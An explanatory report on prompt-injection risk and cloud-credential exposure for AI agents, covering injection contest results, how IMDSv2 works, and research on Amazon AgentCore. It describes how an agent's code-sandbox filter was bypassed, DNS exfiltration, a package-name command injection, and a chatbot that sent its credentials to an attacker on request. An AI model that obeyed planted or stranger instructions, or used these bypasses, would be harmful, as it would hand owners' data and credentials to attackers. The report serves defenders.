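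*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that is the best source for comparing companies. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In the computer-use scenarios, participants planted text in places such as sidebars and advertisements. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep the user from noticing. They succeeded in 3.13% of computer-use attempts overall, with rates of 1.1% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though those models are now old.

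Gray Swan has turned attacks from such contests into a benchmark, and Anthropic reports results on it for newer models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases and 0.3% of coding cases. Across all settings, the attacker succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash (the most resistant model from another company), and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The choice of model clearly matters, but it is less clear how well the combined figures apply to computer use alone.

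Real attackers may succeed less often than these tests suggest. Participants in the contest could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a model will do in a single turn. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Someone who plants text on a supplier's website usually doesn't know which agent will read it or what the agent's owner has asked it to do, and repeated attempts make discovery more likely.

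The actions in the contest, such as marking the wrong email as read, were also close to what the agent was already doing. Downloading and running a viewer is further from comparing prices, so a model might be more likely to treat it as suspicious.

A better attacker can succeed much more often. In coding tests, where agents run commands much as they would in a desktop's terminal, Gray Swan's original Shade attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic found that all of those successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety classifier flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Owners therefore need to know which models answer their agents' requests, including any fallback.

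Tests with fixed attacks can underestimate the risk. *SIR* (2026) describes an attack system that learns from its failed attempts to write better injections. Its injections succeeded more often than a benchmark's fixed ones against all three computer-use agents tested. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written copies of well-known attacks failed in all 40 attempts against frontier models. That is encouraging, but with only 40 attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the copies did not adapt as Shade does.

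*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) collects higher rates, from 24% to 98%, for several kinds of agent and attack, and warns against merging them into one number. Some measure only how often an agent stored the attacker's text in its memory, while others measure how often it went on to do something harmful.

Every attempt in these tests involved a planted attack, so the percentages don't measure what share of ordinary web pages will hijack an agent. They measure how often an agent obeys a hostile page, and the company in the example would also need to know how often its agent meets one. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low success rate can matter if attackers can get their text in front of it often enough.

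## What does IMDSv2 stop, and what does it leave open?

IMDSv2 stops an attacker who can make a machine send only plain web requests, so it helps a lot with an agent that can only fetch web pages. It helps very little with an agent that has a terminal, because an attacker who can run a program on the machine can get a metadata token just as the owner's software does. IMDSv2 helps only if the owner has turned IMDSv1 off, and in 2025 about half of EC2 instances still accepted both versions.

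### How a program gets a metadata token

AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* describes the exchange:

1. The program sends a PUT request to the metadata endpoint. A header on the request gives the number of seconds the token should last, from one second to six hours.
2. The service looks for a header called X-Forwarded-For, which many proxies add when they pass on somebody else's request. If the header is there, the service refuses to issue a token.
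3. Otherwise the service returns a metadata token. By default this reply has a hop limit of 1, which keeps it from travelling beyond the machine.
4. The program asks for the role's name, and then for the role's credentials, with GET requests that carry the token in a header.
5. When the token expires, the program gets another with a new PUT. If the owner requires IMDSv2, a GET without a valid token receives an "unauthorized" error.

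IMDSv2 gives a token to any local program that requests one correctly. The program doesn't need a secret, although AWS's 2019 announcement of IMDSv2 compares the token to a password. There is no practical limit on how many tokens a machine can have at once, and its owner can't use a short token lifetime as a defence because the requesting program sets the lifetime.

Once a program has used a token to collect the role's credentials, they work outside the machine just as well as credentials from IMDSv1.

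### The flaws Amazon had in mind

AWS designed IMDSv2 to protect against SSRF flaws, misconfigured web application firewalls and reverse proxies, and machines that wrongly forward network traffic. In each case, an outsider sends requests through the machine without running anything on it.

The PUT request is the main defence against SSRF, because a simple flaw lets the attacker send only a GET. AWS found many flaws that also let the attacker set headers, but the attacker would still have to change the method to PUT, read the token in the reply and put it into a second request. AWS says these requirements together protect against the "vast majority" of real SSRF flaws, though it gives no number.

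Requiring a PUT request also protects against misconfigured web application firewalls. These firewalls usually pass on a visitor's headers unchanged and add none of their own, so a check for X-Forwarded-For would miss requests sent through them. AWS examined firewalls from other companies and found that the vast majority blocked PUT requests. This makes it more likely that IMDSv2 would have stopped the Capital One breach, though the bank's firewall could have been an exception.

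A reverse proxy passes visitors' requests to the servers behind it, and a badly configured one may also pass them to the metadata endpoint. Most reverse proxies add an X-Forwarded-For header to identify who made the original request, so IMDSv2 rejects token requests that carry it. A proxy that forwards PUT requests without adding the header would still get through, which fits Ullrich's warning about full proxies.

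The hop limit helps protect the token when an instance forwards traffic by mistake, for example because someone has set it up as an open router or VPN. Every device that forwards a packet subtracts one from the packet's hop limit and discards the packet if the result is zero. Ordinary packets might start at 64. If the packet carrying the token starts at 1, it can still reach a program on the instance, because nothing has to forward it, but the instance will discard it rather than forward it to an outsider.

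### Does it stop a hijacked agent?

IMDSv2 stops a hijacked agent from getting credentials if the agent has only a simple fetching tool, or a browser in which it can only click and type. If planted text persuades such an agent to open the metadata address, the agent gets an error instead. This holds even if the attacker fully controls the model, so the owner no longer depends on the model refusing.

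IMDSv2 won't necessarily stop an agent whose tool lets the model choose the HTTP method and headers, or an agent that controls its browser through the automation interface. The other checks don't help much, because neither the tool nor the browser would normally add an X-Forwarded-For header, and the reply doesn't take an extra network hop if the tool or browser runs directly on the instance.

Attackers who can already run code on the machine can get an IMDSv2 token with one extra request, just as any other program can. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, tested AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a sandbox for running code that agents write, and found that its metadata service (MMDS) answered plain requests without a token. Unit 42 said that this made credentials easier to collect but was not a vulnerability in itself, "regardless of whether v1 or v2 MMDS protocols are used".

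Unit 42 considered the missing token a much more serious problem in AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent's own application and isn't meant to run arbitrary code. An SSRF flaw in that application could have let an outsider steal the agent's credentials. Amazon has since required tokens for newly deployed agents.

IMDSv2's token requirement doesn't stop intruders who are already on the machine from querying the metadata service directly. AWS notes in its catalogue of attack techniques that intruders may do this, but in the same entry it says that stealing credentials from the service requires a vulnerable application on an instance where IMDSv2 is optional or not configured. That is broadly right for SSRF, but it can make IMDSv2 seem more protective than it is.

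IMDSv2's token requirement would do little to stop malware that runs on the instance and can request a token itself. The harvester that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured could do this. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), from the cloud monitoring vendor Datadog, describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages and looks for credentials in the metadata service. A coding agent could start such a program by installing an infected package, without any prompt injection.

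### Why it is still worth requiring

Most owners can use IMDSv2 with very little effort or expense. Amazon's current programming libraries use it by default, and AWS doesn't charge for metadata requests. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 70% of EC2 instances had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks. The owners of those instances could probably have made IMDSv2 mandatory on them without breaking anything.

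Tafani-Dereeper, in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, also calls it critical to require IMDSv2 because attackers frequently exploit SSRF. Many agents can only fetch pages, so requiring a token may completely block their route to the credentials. A machine that hosts an agent may also run other software, such as an internal website for reviewing the agent's work. An SSRF flaw in that website would expose the same role, even if nobody had hijacked the agent.

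So it makes sense to require IMDSv2 on every machine that needs the metadata service, but not to count it as protection where the agent can run code. In the price-comparing agent example, the planted "viewer" obtained a metadata token before it collected the credentials, so requiring IMDSv2 would not have changed the result.

### When the agent runs in a container

The hop limit is the only part of IMDSv2 that can stop code from using the service. A container usually has its own virtual network, and the host machine forwards its traffic, which adds a hop. Frichette explains that a program in a Docker container with the default network settings can't use the service when the hop limit is 1, because the reply containing the token never arrives.

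This suits a company that runs its agent in a container and doesn't want the agent to use the host's role. But the protection is easy to lose:

- The owner may raise the limit. Legitimate software in containers often needs metadata too, so AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* suggests increasing the limit to 2. A hijacked agent's code can then get a token from inside the container.
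- The machine may still accept IMDSv1. The hop limit applies to the reply that carries the token, so it doesn't block a plain IMDSv1 request. Some of Amazon's own libraries fall back to IMDSv1 when their token request gets no answer.
- The container may share the host's network. In that case there is no extra hop, and a limit of 1 has no effect on it.

An owner can also have a hop limit of 2 without choosing it. AWS (2022) introduced a setting for machine images, the templates from which instances start, that makes new instances accept only IMDSv2 and raises their default hop limit to 2 so that containers keep working. Amazon turned this setting on for Amazon Linux 2023, one of its standard operating systems. An owner who picks that image has to set the limit back to 1 to keep containers from reaching the service.

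When the software in a container needs only a simple fact, such as the name of its region, AWS suggests passing that fact to the container directly, which lets the hop limit stay at 1.

### How Azure and Google compare

Azure and Google Cloud require a fixed header instead of a token. Azure rejects any request that lacks the header "Metadata: true" or includes X-Forwarded-For. Google Cloud requires the header "Metadata-Flavor: Google", which, according to its *View and query VM metadata*, indicates that the sender meant to ask for metadata and did not send the request unintentionally from an insecure source.

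Neither header is secret, because both companies publish them and they are the same on every machine. Google has no equivalent of the PUT step. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting metadata server access issues* says the server supports only GET, except for a category of metadata that the machine itself can write.

A fixed header works as well as a token against an attacker who can choose only a request's address. IMDSv2 is stronger against an attacker who can also set headers, because a fixed header then fails. AWS claimed in 2019 that its method was "always strictly more effective" than a fixed header. Amazon was promoting its own product a few months after the Capital One breach, but the reasoning holds, since IMDSv2 also requires a special header and adds a PUT request and a value that the attacker has to read from the reply.

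Azure and Google require their headers by default, while many EC2 machines still accept IMDSv1. The table shows whether each setup would keep the credentials from an attacker who can read the replies.

| What the attacker can control | EC2 with IMDSv1 allowed | EC2 with IMDSv2 required | Azure or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Address and headers | No | Yes | No |
| Address, method and headers | No | Usually not | No |
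| A program running directly on the machine | No | No | No, unless an Azure owner restricts which programs may ask |

For an agent with a simple fetching tool, an Azure or Google machine with default settings is therefore safer than an EC2 machine that still allows IMDSv1. If the tool lets the model set headers but sends only GET requests, an EC2 machine that requires IMDSv2 is safer than an Azure or Google machine.

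The exception in the last row is Azure's Metadata Security Protocol with a custom list of approved programs. It can use the operating system's kernel to identify which program sent a request, which neither a token nor a fixed header can do. Microsoft leaves the protocol off by default because nearly every Azure machine uses the metadata service, and stricter checks would break software that depends on a less secure configuration.

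### Supporting IMDSv2 is different from requiring it

An EC2 instance that supports IMDSv2 can still return credentials to a request without a metadata token. The owner chooses whether the token is "optional" or "required". If it is optional, the service treats a request without IMDSv2's headers as an IMDSv1 request and answers it. An attacker can then use IMDSv1, even if all the owner's software uses IMDSv2.

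In 2024, Datadog found that 70% of instances had recently used only IMDSv2, but just 32% required it. So at least 38% of instances were using tokens but still accepted requests without them.

Owners can check what would break before they change the setting. Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, counts the IMDSv1 requests on each instance. If the count stays at zero while the machine starts up and does its normal work, owners can safely require tokens. AWS (2024) added a second count, of rejected IMDSv1 requests, which helps owners find software they missed. They can change the setting while the instance is running.

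Owners who can't switch yet can still get partial protection by setting a storage bucket to reject credentials that came from IMDSv1. This is possible because Amazon marks each set of role credentials with the version of the service that issued it. The setting would protect the price-comparing company's contracts from an agent that had only a simple fetching tool, but not from a program on the desktop, which would request credentials through IMDSv2.

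### How many instances require it?

The share of EC2 instances that require IMDSv2 rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, according to Datadog Security Labs, and Tafani-Dereeper put it at one in two in 2025. The 2025 figure is the latest, since Datadog's November 2026 study doesn't update it. All three figures come from Datadog's customers, who may be more careful than companies that don't pay for cloud monitoring, so the share across all of EC2 could be lower.

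Organisations varied widely around the average. In 2024, 22% did not require IMDSv2 on any of their instances, while 23% required it on all of them. Newer instances were more likely to require it. Among those launched in the two weeks before the study, 42% did, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

Amazon has changed the defaults one at a time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) gives most of the dates:

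| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Amazon releases IMDSv2 and leaves IMDSv1 on |
| March 2023 | Amazon Linux 2023 uses IMDSv2 by default |
| November 2023 | Machines launched through the console's Quick Start accept only IMDSv2 |
| March 2024 | Customers can make IMDSv2 the default for new instances in their account |
| Mid-2024 | Planned date from which newly released instance types accept only IMDSv2 by default |

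These changes still don't cover every new instance. In 2025 Tafani-Dereeper wrote that new instances often allowed both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2. Companies that launch instances from their own images and scripts don't necessarily get the Quick Start or Amazon Linux defaults.

What a particular new instance accepts depends on settings in three places. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains that a choice made at launch overrides the account's default, which in turn overrides the image's. Some combinations have surprising results:

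| Settings | What the new instance accepts |
|---|---|
| Nothing set at launch, in the account or in the image | Both versions |
| Image set to IMDSv2, nothing set elsewhere | IMDSv2 only |
| Account default of IMDSv2 only, nothing set at launch | IMDSv2 only |
| Account default of both versions, image set to IMDSv2 | Both versions |
| Token optional at launch, account default of IMDSv2 only | Both versions |
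| Token optional at launch, account enforcement turned on | The launch fails |

Companies often create agent desktops automatically from a template. If an old template makes the token optional, every desktop created from it will accept IMDSv1, whatever the account's default (fifth row). Enforcement (last row) prevents this by blocking the launch of any such machine.

Both the account default and enforcement apply to one region at a time, so an owner who has set them in Ireland may still be launching unprotected machines in Virginia. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* describes a policy that can apply the settings to several regions and accounts at once. These settings don't change machines that already accept IMDSv1, so the owner has to find those and change or replace each one.

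## What did researchers find when they tested agent platforms?

Three security companies tested Amazon's AgentCore, and all found that code running inside it could read the credentials of its execution role. Sonrai Security did this in a code sandbox that Amazon had described as completely isolated. Unit 42 then found a way to send data out of the same kind of sandbox, and BeyondTrust read credentials from four AgentCore components. Amazon has since changed its metadata service and its documentation, but it still considers it normal for code to read its own role's credentials.

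In these tests, the researchers ran code themselves, or used cloud permissions to make AgentCore run it, and then looked at what the code could reach. None of the tests began with a prompt injection, so they don't measure how often an agent would run an attacker's code. The results are evidence about the later conditions in the price-comparing example, such as whether the code can reach the endpoint and whether it can send data out.

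### The parts of AgentCore

AgentCore became generally available in October 2025, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. BeyondTrust tested the four components below. Each runs in a microVM and gets its credentials from MMDS.

| Component | What it does | Must it have an execution role? |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Hosts an agent application that the customer wrote | Yes |
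| Harness | Runs an agent for the customer, who chooses the model, tools and instructions | Yes |
| Code Interpreter | Runs code, usually code that an agent has written | No |
| Browser | Gives an agent a Chromium browser to control | No |

A customer who creates a code interpreter chooses its network mode. Public mode allows internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. Sandbox mode is the most restrictive. Amazon used to promise in its guide that this mode gave "complete isolation with no external access", and Sonrai Security and Unit 42 both tested that claim.

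### Sonrai Security: credentials in a closed sandbox

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* examined the preview of AgentCore that Amazon released in July 2025. Amazon's ready-made code interpreter includes the AWS command-line tool but no credentials. Customers can create a custom interpreter and give it a role, for example to let an agent's code read files from a storage bucket.

Sonrai found that anyone with permission to invoke a custom interpreter, whether an agent or a person, could run commands with the interpreter's role. A developer who had no access to the bucket could read it by submitting a command to the interpreter, much as the imaginary Alice could use the permissions of a machine she launched.

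In sandbox mode, calls to most Amazon services failed, but those to S3 still worked. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* followed up on this. The interpreter reached S3 through the ordinary API, which requires signed requests, so the sandbox had to contain credentials.

The first attempts to get the role's credentials from MMDS produced a "forbidden" error. Sonrai worked out that a filter was rejecting any submitted code that contained the metadata address or the beginning of the usual metadata path. The researchers rewrote the request so that the forbidden text no longer appeared in one piece, and MMDS returned the credentials.

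Sonrai then used those credentials outside the sandbox to call an Amazon service that the sandbox could not reach. Sandbox mode had limited how code inside it could use the role, but not how someone could use the credentials elsewhere. Suppose a customer gives a sandboxed interpreter a role that can start servers. Code in the sandbox can't start one because it can't contact the service that starts servers, but someone who copies the credentials to a laptop can.

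Sonrai didn't need to bypass the network restrictions, because the sandbox returned the credentials as ordinary command output. A hijacked agent would receive its code's output the same way. If it also had an email tool or a browser, it could pass the credentials on, whatever the interpreter's network mode.

Sonrai reported the filter bypass to Amazon. Amazon replied that access to MMDS was expected behaviour, and that customers were responsible for configuring execution roles and keeping excessive privileges out of interpreter sessions. It also added a page on credentials to its developer guide to make clear that MMDS is exposed even in sandboxes with no other network connection. Sonrai mentions no change to the filter.

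Amazon has at least partly addressed another of Sonrai's complaints. At the time, customers could not attach a policy to an AgentCore component to specify who may use it, but AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now describes such policies.

### Unit 42: plain requests and name lookups

Unit 42 published its results on 7 April 2026 in *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026). The researchers ran code in a sandbox-mode code interpreter, the product's intended use, and found that MMDS returned the role's credentials in response to a request with no metadata token.

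The researchers called the missing token a "critical security regression" in AgentCore Runtime because of the risk from SSRF flaws in customers' applications. Their article doesn't describe an attack on a working agent that had such a flaw.

The researchers then looked through the rest of the metadata and found two undocumented entries. One was a web address for uploading files to an S3 bucket, and the other identified an encryption key. Both seemed to belong to an internal Amazon account. The upload address suggested that the sandbox's network allowed address lookups, because the sandbox would have to look up S3's network address before uploading files there.

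Programs use the domain name system, or DNS, to turn a name like example.com into a numerical address. Unit 42 looked up an Amazon name in the sandbox, and the lookup worked. It then tried google.com, which the sandbox had no obvious reason to look up, and that worked too. The sandbox blocked direct connections to those addresses, but it passed the lookups to outside name servers.

DNS lookups are enough for communication in both directions, because whoever runs a domain's name server sees the names that others look up and decides what to reply. In its published demonstration, Unit 42 set up such a server and received a placeholder secret sent from the sandbox. The researchers had already read real credentials in the same environment, and nothing in their account suggests that these would have been harder to send.

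Sending credentials out through DNS lookups matters more for a hijacked agent than the method Sonrai used. In Sonrai's test, the credentials came back to whoever had submitted the code. With DNS lookups, a program in the sandbox can send them straight to the attacker, even if the model would have refused to pass them on.

Amazon responded to the network finding mainly by correcting its description of sandbox mode. The developer guide now says that a sandboxed interpreter can access S3 and perform DNS lookups. Amazon recommends VPC mode for customers who need complete isolation, along with its DNS firewall to prevent leaks through DNS. Unit 42 does not report that Amazon stopped the lookups in sandbox mode.

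The upload address was a less serious problem. Amazon said its own software uses the address to save logs, and Unit 42 agreed that it appeared to allow uploads to only one location. The researchers identified the internal account behind it from an error message, but Amazon said the exposed identifiers belonged to its infrastructure and not to any customer.

### What Amazon changed in February 2026

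Amazon changed MMDS 89 days after Unit 42 reported the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports its findings to Amazon |
| 18 November 2025 | Amazon replies that it is investigating |
| 14 December 2025 | Amazon asks for more details |
| 28 January 2026 | Amazon comments on the findings and commits to internal fixes |
| 14 February 2026 | Amazon makes tokens the default for new agents, gives owners of older agents a way to turn off plain requests, and adds token support to the code interpreter and browser |
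| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes |

Amazon calls the original service MMDSv1 and the version that uses tokens MMDSv2. As with IMDSv2, it matters whether a component requires tokens or merely supports them, but Unit 42's explanation is hard to follow on this point. It says that accounts new to AgentCore launch both runtimes and tools with MMDSv2 only, but also that the browser and code interpreter have both versions available by default.

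The two statements are compatible if the second one is about accounts that already used AgentCore before 14 February. On that reading, the position in April 2026 was as follows:

| Component | Account new to AgentCore | Account that already used it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime deployed since 14 February | Token required | Token required |
| Runtime deployed earlier | Does not arise | Plain requests accepted unless the owner turns them off |
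| Code interpreter or browser | Token required | Both versions accepted |

Amazon's release notes, which run to November 2026, don't list the change. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that code in the microVM can get the role's credentials, but it doesn't specify which versions of MMDS a runtime accepts. The table therefore depends on what Amazon told Unit 42, and Amazon may have changed the defaults again since April.

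Owners can check whether their own runtimes require a token by looking at the requireMMDSV2 setting, described in Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* (March 2026). If it is true, the runtime rejects requests without a token. Trend Micro treats a false or missing value as meaning that the runtime still accepts them. It doesn't mention the February default, so it is unclear whether a missing value is a problem on a newer runtime, but setting the value to true works in either case.

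The setting is easy to overlook. In March, Amazon's web console did not display it, so owners had to use the command-line tool, one region at a time. Changing it also required owners to re-enter the runtime's existing software image, role and network settings.

Requiring tokens doesn't stop code that is already running in the microVM, as BeyondTrust's tests soon showed.

### BeyondTrust: four components, one design

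One log BeyondTrust published is dated 26 May 2026, more than three months after Amazon's change. The researchers wrote their tests for MMDSv2 and requested a metadata token first. They read execution role credentials from all four AgentCore components in the table.

On Runtime and the harness, BeyondTrust requested the role's credentials using a function that runs a command directly inside an agent's microVM. Amazon had introduced the function in March 2026 so that customers could run software tests or builds without involving the model. The command runs as root, the most powerful user on the machine, and bypasses any guardrails that the customer has set up to screen the agent's inputs and outputs.

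The caller needs only one permission to do this to an existing runtime. Amazon's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes that permission, as does any policy that allows all AgentCore actions. Some people and programs probably have it though nobody decided they should. The attack fails against runtimes that identify callers by signed tokens from a login provider instead of by their Amazon identity.

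BeyondTrust confirmed Sonrai's finding about the code interpreter and credited Sonrai's researcher, Nigel Sood. It also tested the browser, using the automation interface to make requests that an ordinary page could not. The credentials appeared on the browser's screen, so anyone watching the session through the live viewer in Amazon's console could also see them.

An attacker who targets an existing component is limited to the role it has. BeyondTrust also describes a version in which the attacker creates a new component and chooses a more powerful role for it. This requires several more permissions, including permission to assign the role, but it works even in an account where nobody has deployed an agent.

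All of this concerns someone who already has some access to the victim's AWS account and wants more. Hijacking an agent is a different starting point, but it also leads to code running in the microVM, and BeyondTrust found that any code running there can collect the role's credentials.

BeyondTrust's article includes no reply from Amazon, but Amazon's guide largely matches the article's description. AWS says that the harness adds no layer of security between the caller and the microVM, and that not everyone who can invoke an agent should be able to run commands in it. It also advises customers to give an execution role no more privileges than the people and programs that can invoke the agent have. Those callers would then have little to gain from the role.

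### A package name that ran commands

On 28 September 2026 BeyondTrust published details of two flaws that Amazon did accept as vulnerabilities. They were in the AgentCore software development kit, a library for connecting Python programs to the platform. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the findings.

The kit has a helper function that installs extra software packages in a code interpreter by building an installation command around the package name. The function rejected names that contained certain special characters, but its list of blocked characters was incomplete, so an attacker could add their own command through the name. BeyondTrust used this flaw to read the interpreter's role credentials.

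| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-12530 | CVE-2026-16796 |
| Public advisory | 19 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Affected versions of the kit | 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | All before 1.18.1 |
| Fixed in | 1.6.1 | 1.18.1 |

The dates come from GitLab's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) and AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). Amazon's first fix replaced the list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule for package names. BeyondTrust bypassed that rule too, using a less common part of the naming syntax. Anyone who installed the June update but no later one was still exposed. Amazon scored both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer version.

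These flaws matter even in a product built to run code, because a developer may restrict what the interpreter runs. For example, an application might supply all the code itself and let the user or the model choose only which packages to install. The flaws let whoever chose the package run any command.

Credentials were at risk only if all of these were true:

- an attacker could influence the package name;
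- the application used a vulnerable version of the kit;
- it used a custom code interpreter with an execution role.

BeyondTrust suggests that the package name could come from a user, a list of required packages in an untrusted code repository, or other untrusted content that an agent processes. The last two resemble the way a prompt injection would arrive, so this is the AgentCore finding most relevant to hijacked agents. However, Mascellino doesn't describe a test in which planted text led an agent to use such a name. Amazon advises customers to upgrade and never to pass the helper a package name that comes from a model or an untrusted source.

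### Expected behaviour or a failure of isolation?

Amazon and the researchers agree that code in an AgentCore microVM can read its role's credentials, but they disagree about whether a customer should have expected this access.

Amazon treats the microVM as the security boundary and everything inside it as the customer's responsibility. AWS says it gives each user session its own microVM, prevents code inside from reaching other customers' work, and shuts down the microVM and wipes its memory when the session ends. None of the researchers broke out of the microVM, and BeyondTrust said the boundary held in its tests of the software kit.

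Amazon's position also makes practical sense, because a customer who gives an interpreter a role wants the code inside to use it, and programs on AWS use a role by obtaining its credentials. BeyondTrust acknowledges that EC2 has worked this way for years.

The researchers' case depends on the word "sandbox" and on Amazon's promise of complete isolation. A customer who believed the promise might reasonably have given a sandboxed interpreter a more powerful role than an interpreter with internet access, assuming that anything stolen would stay inside. Unit 42 says that customers often do this but gives no figures, so the claim is a plausible guess.

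Amazon's text filter also seems inconsistent with its reply to Sonrai. If code is supposed to be able to read the credentials, Amazon has little reason to reject code that mentions the address. Amazon may have meant the filter as a small extra obstacle, but it could mislead a customer, who might try a metadata request, see it fail and conclude that the endpoint was closed.

Unit 42 and Amazon disagree less than the researchers' headlines suggest. Unit 42 does not consider readable credentials in the code interpreter a vulnerability on their own. Amazon started requiring tokens for new agents and fixed both flaws in the software kit. These changes make it harder for an outsider to get a request or a command into the microVM, but anything already inside can still get the credentials.

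Amazon's position on credentials is reasonable, provided that customers know about it. Its claim of complete network isolation was wrong, since data left the sandbox and reached the researchers' server in Unit 42's testing.

The phrase "its own role's credentials" can understate the risk, however, because the code may have come from a web page that the agent visited an hour ago. An owner should assume that an attacker who gets any code into the microVM also gets the role's credentials. Unit 42's follow-up, "Agent God Mode", and "AgentCorruption", from the security company Zenity, examine what an attacker can gain from the role.

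### Agents that share a machine

In August 2026 Amazon added an option called Instances, which runs agents on EC2 machines in the customer's own account instead of in microVMs. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, several agents can run on one machine, and any code on it can read the credentials of every agent there. This is a wider exposure than any the researchers found.

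Suppose one agent reads customer emails and has a role that can do almost nothing, while another on the same machine has a role that can issue refunds. If an attacker hijacks the email agent and gets it to run a program, that program can also collect the refund role's credentials, despite the limits on the email agent's own role.

Each session gets its own machine, so AWS tells customers to keep agents that need different permissions in separate sessions. It also says that all agents on a machine must trust one another, which is a hard requirement to meet if one of them reads text written by strangers.

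### Google, Microsoft and hosted desktops

The tests by Sonrai, Unit 42 and BeyondTrust cover only AgentCore, so they don't show whether Google's and Microsoft's managed agent platforms, or desktops that a provider hosts for agents, expose credentials in the same way. On an ordinary virtual machine from either company, local programs can usually get credentials for any identity attached to it. But the operator of a managed platform can block the metadata endpoint, or attach no identity, before the customer's code starts.

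Results from AgentCore's microVMs don't necessarily apply to Amazon's other products. Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents, for example, is a separate environment that gives an agent a Windows or Linux desktop, with tools for clicking, typing and viewing the screen. Since November 2026, agents in the AgentCore harness have been able to connect to it.

Owners of agents on any of these platforms need to find out whether the environment has a cloud identity, whose account that identity belongs to, and whether code in the environment can obtain its credentials. A quick check can wrongly suggest that there is no role. In Sonrai's sandbox, a call to the Amazon service that reports a caller's identity failed because the sandbox couldn't reach that service, even though the role's credentials were available.

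## How far can one stolen role reach?

An attacker with a stolen role can reach everything its permissions cover, which might be one storage bucket or every AI agent in a company's cloud account. On 8 October 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack that began with one chat message to a public agent on Amazon's AgentCore. The agent revealed its credentials, and its default role gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. Amazon has since narrowed that role, but owners still have to decide what each agent's role may do.

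### What decides the damage

In security, a component's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after taking it over. A stolen role's blast radius depends on the actions the role permits, the resources those actions cover, and how long the attacker's access lasts.

The price-comparing agent's role can read one bucket, so a thief gets only the company's supplier contracts. Suppose whoever set up the desktop had instead let the role read every bucket in the account, to avoid looking up the right name. The agent would work exactly as before, so nobody would have a reason to notice. But the same planted download would also give the thief the company's payroll files, database backups and anything else it keeps in storage. Capital One's firewall had a similarly over-broad role.

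| What the role permits | What a thief can do | What is left after the credentials expire |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the contracts bucket | Copy the contracts | The copies |
| Reading every bucket | Copy every stored file | The copies, including any passwords in them |
| Every storage action on every bucket | Also change or delete files, and open buckets to outsiders | Damaged files, and any access the thief has set up |
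| Changing users and permissions as well | Take almost any permission in the account | Permanent keys the thief has created |

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists granting every storage action "for convenience" as a common mistake with agent roles. Another is letting agents edit permission policies, because they can then give themselves more permissions.

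The last column shows why short-lived credentials limit the damage less than one might expect. Six hours is long enough to copy a lot of data, and a password found in a backup works until someone changes it.

### One chat message to a public agent

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack on a simple agent built with Strands, a software kit for making agents, and given the kit's ready-made tool for sending web requests. The researchers asked the agent in the chat to fetch its metadata and send the result to a server they controlled, and it did. A tool that runs shell commands worked just as well. Zenity blamed the platform rather than the tools, writing that "anything that can generate outbound traffic reaches IMDS just the same".

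Sonrai, Unit 42 and BeyondTrust supplied the code or the command themselves in their tests, but in Zenity's test a language model collected the credentials because a stranger asked it to. The attacker could type the request directly into the public chatbot, without planting text on a web page. However, Zenity built the agent itself, and we can't tell from one agent how many companies' agents would comply.

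The researchers then used the credentials on their own computer, where the rest of the attack depended on the role. Amazon had not limited the default role to the agent that held it. These were its most useful permissions:

| What it opened | Permission | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | List the account's log groups | Listed every agent in the region, with the IDs of their memories |
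| Source code | Read every container image | Downloaded the agents' software, with their source code and anything else packed inside |
| Other agents | Invoke any agent | Called internal agents that outsiders were never supposed to reach |
| Conversations | List users, sessions and messages | Read private conversations |
| Memory | Create and delete entries | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
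| Stored secrets | Read secrets and API keys | Retrieved keys and login secrets for connected services |

AgentCore puts each agent's name in the name of its log group, so an attacker who can list log groups can learn the agents' names, even though the listing doesn't reveal the logs' contents.

Suppose a retailer has a public agent that answers questions about opening hours and an internal one that answers employees' questions about pay. The public agent handles no confidential information, so the retailer may not have worried much about hijacking. But a thief who stole the public agent's old default role could use it to find the pay agent, read what employees had told it, and question it directly.

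Stored secrets can extend the damage beyond AWS. If the pay agent also had a key to the company's chat system, the thief could use that key, and no change to an AWS role would prevent that.

### Why altered memory outlasts the credentials

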